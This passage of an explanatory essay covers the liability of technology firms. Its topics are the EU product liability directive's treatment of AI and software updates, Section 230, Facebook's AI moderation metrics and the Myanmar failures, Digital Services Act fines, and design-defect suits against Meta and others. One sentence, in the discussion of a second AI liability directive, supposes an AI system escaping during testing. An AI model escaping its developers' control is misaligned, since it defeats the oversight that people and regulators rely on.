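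The British sub-postmasters faced nearly the opposite rule, because courts presumed that Horizon was working. The directive would not have helped with their criminal trials or their business losses, but it does put a company at a legal disadvantage if it withholds technical records from someone it has injured.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. This defence is better suited to products that stay the same after sale than to software that changes every week. Under the directive, a company remains liable for defects that arise from its own updates, from machine learning within its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. It is in control for as long as it can supply updates. A customer who negligently fails to install an update may lose some or all of the compensation. Releasing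 an improved version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a company has less reason to delay a repair for fear of appearing to admit a defect.

The directive also addresses the problem of many hands. If a small firm builds a product on a large company's defective model, an injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two can then argue about who should bear the cost. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a company owes. Tesla owed less compensation in Florida because of McGee's fault, but under the European rule the manufacturer of a defective car would owe the victims the full amount and could then try to recover some of it from the driver. A company also cannot use licence terms to limit what it owes an injured person.

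Companies can still use one technical defence, the development-risk defence. A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. If the company still controls the software after release, knowledge that emerges during that period also counts. A developer could argue that nobody could have predicted a particular answer from its model. That argument seems weak because such models are well known to give dangerous answers sometimes, but it might work better for a kind of failure that researchers had never seen. Courts will have to decide how specific the knowledge must be to defeat the defence.

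Under the directive, people can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not count by themselves. A job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm would therefore have to rely on other laws. The French trade publication ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear any losses that its AI agent causes. The directive would not change that, because those losses are purely financial.

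### National laws and the missing AI directive

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text implied a start one day later, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the 27 member states, reports a correction. Older products remain under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified, in which case they count as new. An update or an AI system's continued learning can be a substantial modification, so some existing systems may come under the new rules as they change.

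Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed a law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria's justice ministry had consulted on a draft, but no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December.

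Delay matters because a directive binds governments, and an individual generally cannot enforce it directly against a company. Judges should interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A person injured by software might therefore have a stronger right to court-ordered disclosure of evidence in Germany than in a country that has missed the deadline.

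National laws will still differ in places after every country has transposed the directive. Finland does not allow the development-risk defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Finnish and Swedish drafts omit the word "excessive" from the test of how hard a claim must be to prove. That could help people injured by complex AI systems, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits it and expects that courts may have to decide.

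In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI liability directive, for claims that product liability does not cover. It would have helped people sue under national fault-based rules, including people who had suffered discrimination or lost money. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

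Members of the European Parliament were still arguing about the withdrawal in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green. The revised directive already treats AI systems as products, so her comparison supports that directive better than it supports a second one. Her argument that a new law should also cover testing and development is stronger. The existing directive applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, so it may not cover a system that escapes during a test.

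Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on the safety of AI systems. This is a fair objection to adding more safety rules, but it does not really address liability. Regulators can fine a company for breaking the Act, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation.

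## What happened when platforms treated harmful content as a detection problem?

For decades, people harmed by a post on an American platform could rarely sue the platform, mainly because of Section 230, a 1996 law under which online platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. By contrast, people injured by a badly designed machine can usually sue its manufacturer. Section 230 left platforms to decide which posts to remove and how to judge their own success. From about 2016, the largest platforms increasingly described moderation as a task for software.

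### Why the law left moderation to the platforms

Congress was reacting to two court decisions about defamation. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a newsletter it had carried without reviewing. Four years later a state court held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating.

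The statute, *47 U.S.C. § 230(c)-(e)* (1996), reversed this. No platform "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. The statute also protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. In the official text published by GovInfo, Congress says it aims to remove "disincentives" to developing blocking and filtering technologies, among other goals. It hoped companies would build filters once they were free of liability, but it did not require them to.

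Courts read Section 230's protection broadly. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user posted adverts for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained that AOL was slow to act. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that AOL was immune even if it had known about the posts. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, Butler, Davisson and colleagues (2022), lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, urged the Supreme Court to read the law as barring only claims that hold a platform liable in the same way as the person who wrote the post. The court decided the case in 2023 without interpreting Section 230. Some people have since avoided the law's bar by suing over a platform's design.

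Immunity also meant platforms rarely had to explain themselves in court. When a judge dismisses a case at the outset, the company usually doesn't have to hand over its internal records. The public therefore learned about moderation largely from figures the companies chose to publish and from leaks.

### Moderation as classification

Platforms can find copies of images and videos they have already banned by computing a digital fingerprint of each one and comparing new uploads with the list. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share fingerprints of terrorist material.

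Detecting new material requires a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. People label thousands of posts according to the company's rules, and the model learns to predict the labels. The company then sets thresholds for acting on the scores. It might delete posts that score above 0.95, show those between 0.7 and 0.95 to fewer people or send them to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone. A lower threshold for deletion would catch more hate speech but also delete more posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, so somebody has to choose which mistakes to tolerate, as with the hypothetical skin cancer detector.

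Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented this approach to two Senate committees on 10 April 2018. They had summoned him after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of up to 87 million users, but the senators also asked about hate speech and election interference. He mentioned AI about 23 times in five hours, according to The Washington Post.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018), Zuckerberg wrote, "I'm responsible for what happens here," and did not use AI to deny that responsibility. He also promised to increase security and content review staff from about 15,000 people to more than 20,000, and warned investors that this would reduce profits.

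The technical framing is clearer in how Zuckerberg described progress. In the U.S. congressional hearing record, he called Facebook's work against terrorist propaganda a success because, of the ISIS and al-Qaida content it took down, AI systems had flagged 99% before any human saw it. When Senator Dianne Feinstein asked how Facebook had done better in recent elections, he cited new AI tools and the removal of tens of thousands of fake accounts. Neither answer indicated how much Facebook had missed.

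He was more cautious about hate speech, which he said depended on linguistic nuance. He hoped AI tools would handle some of that nuance within five to 10 years, and admitted that the current error rate was higher than he would like. The forecast was reasonable, and language models have since become far better at handling nuance. But it also gave the company time, as Volkswagen's promised repair had.

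### Myanmar

People in Myanmar could not wait that long. More than 650,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, had fled the country since August 2017. NDTV's *Facebook's Zuckerberg Vows to Work Harder to Block Hate Speech in Myanmar* reports that the chairman of a United Nations fact-finding mission said social media had played a "determining role".

A week before the hearing, Zuckerberg had told the news site Vox that Facebook's systems had detected and stopped messages inciting violence in Myanmar. Civil society groups there replied in an open letter that they had found the messages themselves and alerted the company. "Your system, in this case, was us," they wrote. Zuckerberg apologised for not making their role clear.

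At the hearing, Senator Patrick Leahy described a post calling for the death of a Muslim journalist. He said it had gone straight through Facebook's detection system and that Facebook removed it only after repeated attempts and the involvement of civil society groups. Zuckerberg answered that Facebook was hiring dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers, working with local groups to identify people who spread hate, and setting up a team to make product changes for Myanmar and similar countries.

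None of these steps was simply a better classifier, and two mainly involved people. When Leahy pressed Zuckerberg about a particular failure, he gave a largely institutional answer. Reuters reported later that year that in early 2015 only two people reviewing problem posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. The shortage would have hurt the software too, because a Burmese classifier needs examples labelled by someone who reads Burmese. A technical account of Myanmar that began with the model's poor performance would therefore have been true but left out a staffing decision.

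In November 2018 Facebook reported that it was finding 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it, up from 13% at the end of 2017. This was probably a real improvement, but it came more than a year after the Rohingya exodus began. The percentage also covered only the hate speech Facebook removed, so it didn't measure how much stayed up.

### How the choice of metric shaped accountability

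Facebook called this percentage its proactive rate. It leaves out posts that break the rules but are never removed. Suppose users publish 1,000 posts that break a platform's rules. The platform removes 50 of them, and its software found 48 of those before any user complained. Its proactive rate is 48 out of 50, or 96%, while its removal rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

The proactive rate can also rise while moderation gets worse. Suppose the platform used to remove another 10 posts after complaints, but then made its complaint form harder to use. If fewer people complained, it could remove fewer of those posts, and its proactive rate would rise.

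| Invented example | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed after software found them | 48 | 48 |
| Removed after a user's complaint | 12 | 2 |
| Proactive rate | 80% | 96% |
| Removal rate | 6% | 5% |

The software is no better after the change, and the platform removes fewer posts. An outsider who saw only the proactive rate would think the software had improved a great deal.

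In October 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's efforts to control hate speech. According to Slashdot's *New Internal Documents Contradict Facebook's Claims that AI Can Enforce Its Rules* (2021), Facebook was spending $104 million a year on reviewing suspected hate speech in 2019, and a manager proposed "hate speech cost controls". Facebook cut the time that reviewers spent on users' complaints and added steps to the complaints process. The Journal concluded that these changes made Facebook's AI look more successful in the company's public statistics. Facebook replied that it had spent the savings on improving its algorithms and had since removed some of the extra steps.

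The same documents included estimates of how much the software caught. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reports that in mid-2019 a senior engineer calculated that automated systems removed posts accounting for just 2% of hate speech views on the platform. He doubted that the figure could exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. In March 2021 another team estimated the share at 3–5%, and at 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

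Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president for integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but he conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He preferred prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating content. The prevalence of hate speech was about 0.05%, having fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters.

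These figures could all be correct because they are shares of different totals. The 97% was a share of what Facebook removed, the 3–5% was a share of the hate speech that people viewed, and the 0.05% was a share of everything that people viewed. Critics sometimes treated the figures as contradictory. *How Facebook Hides How Terrible It Is With Hate Speech*, an October 2021 article, sets the public figure of more than 90% against the internal 3–5%.

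Prevalence is the better public measure of users' exposure, and Rosen was right that deleting posts is only one way to reduce it. Facebook also demoted doubtful posts, showing them to fewer people. But the leaked estimates suggest that automated deletion contributed little. If it prevented 5% of the views that hate speech would otherwise have had, prevalence without it would have been only about 0.053%. The fall of almost half must have come mostly from something else, perhaps demotion or changes in what users posted. According to the leaked documents, users whose posts Facebook demoted rather than deleted went unpunished.

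A worldwide average can also hide a severe problem in one country. Suppose a country accounts for 1% of Facebook's views and one in 100 of those views is of hate speech, while prevalence everywhere else is 0.04%. The worldwide figure would still be about 0.05%. This concern is realistic because Facebook had no list of hate speech terms for Afghanistan and so could not build filters to catch the worst posts there, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021).

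Rosen pointed out that outside experts had reviewed the metrics and that Facebook had agreed to an audit by the accounting firm EY. An auditor can confirm that a company calculated prevalence correctly, but not whether it should have published a removal rate or separate figures for Myanmar or Afghanistan.

### The responsible AI team

Measuring how well software detects harmful posts does not explain why the platform showed those posts to so many people. To find that out, a company has to examine its ranking system, which chooses what appears in each user's feed.

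Facebook had a team that might have done this. Its leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had helped build the machine-learning systems that made the feed more engaging. Hao (2021) reports in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* that models that maximise engagement also favour controversy, misinformation and extremism. Yet the team concentrated on AI bias, such as whether a model performed worse for one group of users than for another. Hao attributes this to the company's desire for growth, because work on bias could help it avoid regulation, while reducing misinformation could lower engagement. She also reports that Facebook's leaders repeatedly weakened or halted efforts to clean up misinformation.

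Facebook replied that the work was not the job of any single team, and its executives pointed to the separate and much larger teams that dealt with misinformation. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that nobody was working on the problem. It does less to answer the charge that leaders blocked changes that would have cost engagement, because such changes could be blocked whichever team proposed them. Hao's account of the company's motives rests largely on interviews, however, and bias was a real problem that deserved a team of its own. (Other companies' ethics teams have had similar difficulties.)

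The story suggests that technical work need not distract from responsibility. Ranking is as much an engineering problem as bias is, and studying it would have brought an engineer close to examining the company's business model. Facebook chose between two technical problems and gave the team the one whose solution was likely to cost the company less.

### Does automation hide the decisions?

Robert Gorwa, Reuben Binns and Christian Katzenbach argued in *Algorithmic Content Moderation* (2020) that automation could make existing problems worse even if the software worked well. It could make moderation harder to understand and complicate questions of fairness, since a single rule affects groups who speak differently. It could also obscure the fact that decisions about speech are political. A user who reads that a system "detected" hate speech may forget that someone at the company defined it.

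Tarleton Gillespie, in *Content Moderation, AI, and the Question of Scale* (2020), questioned the premise that platforms are so large that only software can moderate them. Platforms are this large partly because they pursued growth. If a platform cannot moderate well at its present size, that may be a reason to limit its growth rather than to automate.

The main difficulty with Gillespie's argument is that breaking up a platform would not reduce the number of posts. If ten companies replaced Facebook, together they would need about as many reviewers, and each would have less money to build tools. Reviewing is also harmful work. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators, many of whom had developed psychological problems after viewing violent material. Some automation therefore seems unavoidable, but this doesn't settle how much a company should use,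 or whether it should enter a country before it has hired people who speak the language.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has made a stronger case for thinking in terms of systems. She argued in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that mistakes are inevitable at this scale, so companies should choose openly which kinds to prefer. On this view, error rates can expose a decision that arguments over individual posts would hide. Facebook's metrics did give outsiders something to question. A critic who knows how a company defines its proactive rate can explain what the rate leaves out, but the missing numbers became available only through a leak.

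### What Meta withdrew in 2025

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would stop using software to look for many less serious violations. Its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and Meta would generally wait for users to report other violations. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and ended its US fact-checking programme. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company would catch "less bad stuff".

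Meta had a serious reason to change its enforcement, since its systems also deleted many innocent posts. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying and harassment to a surge of violating posts in March, so the change in enforcement may not be the whole explanation.

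Whether the new balance is better depends on how one weighs wrongful deletions against harmful posts that stay up. In 2018, Zuckerberg had described limited detection as a problem that engineers would gradually solve. Seven years later, Meta chose to detect less than it could. Nobody in the United States could hold it to the earlier promise, because it had never had a legal duty to keep looking for harmful posts. Loosening the rules also changed what the metrics measured, since posts that the new rules allow don't count towards prevalence.

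### When measurement becomes a duty

European Union law now requires the largest platforms to assess such risks. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these services must assess "systemic risks" arising from their design, functioning or use, including their algorithms. They must also reduce those risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

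The Act keeps a safe harbour for hosts that don't know about illegal material or that remove it promptly once they do, so a platform isn't liable for every illegal post. The new duty concerns the system as a whole. A company can still describe illegal content as a detection problem, but it has to show how well its detection works.

The clearest example so far is the European Commission's decision in July 2026 to fine AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. Retail Insight Network reports that AliExpress had overstated how well its detection and removal systems worked, partly because it ignored the gap between the number of its moderators and the amount of content they had to review. Traders could get round its controls, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner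 responsible, said "Scale is not an excuse" in the Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said that it had invested substantially in risk assessment and product safety. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) adds that the company reportedly intends to appeal, so a court may change the result. Even so, the Commission treated a technical claim about accuracy and an institutional fact about staffing as parts of the same breach, which no regulator had the power to do in Myanmar.

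The Commission had issued two earlier fines: €120 million to X, formerly Twitter, in December 2025, mainly for transparency failures, and €200 million to the marketplace Temu in 2026. In October it accepted Temu's plan to use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its changes reduce the risk of illegal content (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026).

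Meta has so far avoided a fine under the Act. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted its binding promise to make illegal content easier to report, a process that had sometimes taken up to 20 clicks, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). In 2019 Facebook had been free to add such obstacles, even though they made its proactive rate look better. Three days after accepting the promise, the Commission issued a preliminary finding, which Meta can still contest, that the company had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, and Meta lacked adequate measures to detect the fake accounts behind many of the adverts.

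The Act has yet to be tested on its hardest cases. The fines against the two marketplaces concerned illegal products, and people disagree less about whether a toy is unsafe than about whether a post is hate speech. A regulator that demanded better detection of hate speech could push platforms into deleting lawful posts, which is the mistake Meta said it was trying to correct. The fines go to public funds, so they don't compensate the people who were harmed. The Act allows users to seek compensation under EU and national law, but Peers notes that courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can sue platforms to enforce its obligations.

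## How did lawsuits over platform design get around immunity for content?

Section 230 bars only claims that treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. A claim can therefore survive if the duty the platform broke has nothing to do with publishing, or if the harmful information came from the platform itself. Lawyers for injured users have tried both arguments and had more success with the first, which they usually make by describing the harm as the result of a fault in how the company built its product.

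### From Grindr to Snapchat

An early attempt failed. In 2016 Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend began posing as him on Grindr, a dating app, and sent more than 1,000 men to Herrick's home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about 100 times. He then sued, arguing that the app was defective because it lacked common tools for detecting abusive accounts. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 barred the claim. The men came because of what the impersonator had written, and the missing tools would have worked by finding and removing his profiles. The court therefore thought Herrick's claim of an engineering failure was a demand that Grindr moderate content.

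Two years later, parents in Wisconsin got past immunity by suing over a feature that was dangerous whatever anyone posted. Snapchat's Speed Filter let users display their current speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men died when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. The parents of two of them alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let them sue. It held that Snap had to take reasonable care to design a safe product, whether or not it also published other people's content. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* calls this distinction between design and publishing "an important limiting principle".

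Snap could have removed the filter without deleting or changing any messages, but Grindr would have had to act on someone's profile to protect Herrick. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the filter was defective, but Snap removed it within weeks.

The other argument succeeded in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, aged 10, died after TikTok's recommendation system showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Supreme Court had recently indicated that a platform's choices in compiling other people's posts can be its own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a recommendation is TikTok's own speech, it is not information from someone else, so Section 230 does not cover it.

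Other appeals courts disagree. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit treated matching users with content as part of publishing. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim, because arranging and sorting other people's posts is what publishers do.

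*Anderson* also carries a risk for plaintiffs, because if a recommendation is the company's own speech, the company can invoke the First Amendment to defend it. Plaintiffs who model their claims on *Lemmon* avoid this risk by relying as little as possible on speech.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The largest test of the design argument began in July 2023, when a young woman known in court as K.G.M. filed suit in Los Angeles against several social media companies. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that their design had addicted her and damaged her mental health. Her case was one of many before Judge Carolyn Kuhl.

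That October, Kuhl dismissed the strict product liability claims in these cases but let the negligence claims continue. She reasoned that the negligence claims rested on the platforms' design features and "not the specific content viewed by plaintiffs", according to Carrier Management (2023). A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge handling similar lawsuits in the same state, disagreed about one of those features. She held that Section 230 barred design claims about endless feeds, though she later let the plaintiffs argue that the companies should have warned people about such features.

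Meta tried to end K.G.M.'s case before trial. It argued that infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so that a feed never ends, had only led her to watch content, so her complaint was really about the content. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Kuhl replied that a feature can cause harm even if it works by keeping someone looking at harmful posts. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll itself hurt her and that YouTube's autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, contributed to her addiction. Kuhl also rejected a "but-for" test, under which Section 230 would cover any harm that could not have happened without other people's posts. That test would protect social media companies from nearly every claim, because a platform without posts could do almost no harm.

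Meta had also asked for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings. Kuhl refused because California procedure does not let a judge decide parts of a claim before trial. The companies therefore could not remove features from the case one at a time, and the jury considered them together. A finding of negligence does not show how much of the harm jurors attributed to each feature, such as autoplay or notifications.

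The jury instructions restricted the design argument. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026), a critique of the verdict published by the American Enterprise Institute, quotes them. Jurors could not hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform, or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. They could consider only harm from the platform's design or operation, and only if the company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing it.

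K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore gave up the chance to blame Meta for the kind of choice that Nylah Anderson's mother objected to. Even if Instagram had chosen to show K.G.M. posts that encouraged self-harm, jurors could not count that choice against Meta. Some accounts of the trial list recommendation algorithms among the features the jury condemned, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction.

TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which lasted five weeks. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent in designing their platforms and failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* reports that the jury assigned 70% of the liability to Meta and 30% to Google, or about $4.2 million and $1.8 million.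 Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so it earned its share of the damages in less than an hour. But K.G.M.'s lawsuit was a test case, and about 1,600 similar cases were pending in California alone. At $6 million each, they would cost $9.6 billion.

The companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused on 9 June. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", as Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports.

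Both companies filed notices of appeal in July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) notes that they would present their detailed arguments in later filings. The law professor Gregory Dickinson, who favours judge-made rules over special AI statutes, told Scientific American that K.G.M. is in a strong position on the facts, because appeals courts generally defer to juries on evidence and causation. She will find it harder to persuade judges that the distinction between design and content is sound.

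No second Los Angeles jury has tested that distinction, and settlements have left the legal question open, though they involved far more money than the verdict. A trial of claims by two more teenagers was due to begin in the autumn, but Meta settled with both. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled during jury selection. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every state and territory and to change how its apps work for teenagers.

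Two appeals courts have ruled on narrower points. In August the Ninth Circuit dismissed an early appeal by Meta in the federal cases, holding that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but not an immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). A company whose defence fails early may therefore have to produce documents and witnesses at a trial before an appeals court considers whether the statute protects it. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). So even if courts accept the design argument, it may not help everyone who bears some of the cost.

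### New Mexico and the company's own statements

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The two cases rested on different legal theories, though news reports often paired them. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued under a consumer protection law, and the jury found that Meta had misrepresented how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. The penalty was much larger than the Los Angeles award partly because the law imposes a penalty for each violation instead of compensating one person's injury.

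Deception claims get around Section 230 more simply. When a company tells the public that its platform is safe, the statement is its own, so there is no need to separate the feed's design from its content. The patients' surviving claims against UnitedHealth similarly rest on what the insurer told its members about who makes decisions.

Critics still see the verdict as an evasion. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) argues that it gives state officials a new way to punish platforms for what their users say. The argument has some merit, because almost any company that moderates content says it tries to keep people safe, and any serious failure could make that statement look false. Companies might respond by publishing less about safety, which would make them harder to hold to account. A court could reduce the problem by requiring proof that the company made a specific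 claim it had reason to know was untrue.

The second phase of the case, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard without a jury, dealt more directly with design. In August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the community as a whole, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. He compared Meta's platforms to a factory, the content on them to the factory's products, and the harm to children to its pollution. He also ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use, restrictions on notifications and tighter controls on contact from adults, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

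Yet he did not order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, the features at the centre of K.G.M.'s case. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* reports that he thought these were matters for legislators or regulators, because changing them at one company could put it at an unreasonable disadvantage. He also ordered no changes to the design of algorithms, and PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* quotes him describing the state's proposals as "vague and aspirational". Describing a harm as a design problem can thus persuade a court that the company is responsible without giving the court an acceptable redesign to order. Meta plans to appeal.

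In October, another judge ordered Meta to pay a far larger penalty for deception, $25 billion, in a separate New Mexico case after a jury found over 43 million violations, or roughly $580 for each. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the case concerned what Facebook had told users about control of their data before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Claims Journal adds that the jury also found Facebook had misled users about how it handled hate speech. Meta could be liable for how it described its efforts even though it had no duty to detect hate speech well. Meta says it will win on appeal.

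### What the internal documents had to show

The parents in *Lemmon* needed little inside information to start their case, because anyone could open Snapchat and see the filter. The danger of infinite scroll is less obvious. To prove negligence, K.G.M. had to show that a careful company would have foreseen the harm and done something about it, and the best evidence of what a company foresaw is usually in its own files. Punitive damages required more than negligence. Kuhl found substantial evidence that Meta had shown "a willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of young users, in a passage quoted by Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that represents plaintiffs.

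Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering leader, told Scientific American that Instagram once showed users the message "you're all caught up" when they reached the end of new posts, but later added suggested posts below it so that people could keep scrolling. This kind of history can support a design claim because it suggests that a natural stopping point was technically feasible. Béjar also said that reviewers never seriously asked what harm was intrinsic to features such as autoplay. If he is right, there may be no memo recording the danger and therefore less evidence that the company knew of it, although failing to ask can itself be careless.

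In a deception case, the state has to compare the company's public statements with what its staff knew. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) describes documents from the two trials. They include a policy under which users could report an account 16 times for predatory behaviour before it faced a ban, and a July 2020 report, "Child Safety State of Play", that listed weaknesses in Instagram. Emails indicated that staff had left some of Facebook's safeguards out of Instagram to avoid slowing its growth. These documents could support either a design claim or a deception claim. The 16-report limit, for example, is a design choice that also casts doubt on a public promise of safety.

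The Bloomberg Government article, by two advisers to companies, recommends that lawyers join product teams early and look for foreseeable harms. That could make products safer, but it could also lead engineers to record fewer of their worries, or companies to claim legal privilege over the discussions. In either case, the next plaintiff would find less evidence.

### Can a feed be separated from its contents?

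Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, thinks the distinction between design and content behind the K.G.M. verdict is "illusory". He argues that social media companies publish content, and that choosing how to gather and present it is part of publishing. He expects plaintiffs always to describe those choices as design if doing so lets them avoid the statute.

Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* quotes a thought experiment in which Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, makes the same point. If Instagram kept its infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications but showed only videos of paint drying, Masnick argues, nobody would become addicted. He concludes that infinite scroll is not harmful in itself.

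Platformer answers by reversing the thought experiment. The posts about eating disorders and self-harm stay, but users must press a button to see each new one, and there is no autoplay or notifications. Fewer people would probably come to harm. Together, the two thought experiments suggest that the harm requires both the content and the design. The design can still be at fault. In *Larsen*, the court let the driver sue over the steering column even though it would have hurt nobody without a crash.

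Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a browser extension that removes infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations from social media sites. People who used it spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on the sites, according to Scientific American. The study was small, and the extension removed several features at once, so the effect of infinite scroll alone is unknown. Time spent is also a poor measure of mental health.

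Goldman's objection is much stronger against ranking. Turning off autoplay leaves the same videos available, but changing a ranking system changes which posts people see. R Street therefore wants courts to require plaintiffs to identify a specific design decision that is harmful regardless of the information it delivers. Otherwise, it fears, the same argument will spread to chatbots, where almost every answer reflects some design decision. Kuhl's instruction came close to R Street's rule because it excluded recommendations.

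Calling something a design defect hasn't always worked, either. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which had decided *Lemmon*, held that Section 230 barred a suit by a boy whom Grindr had matched with adult men who raped him. Much as the New York court had in Herrick's case, it reasoned that preventing such matches would require Grindr to monitor its users' content.

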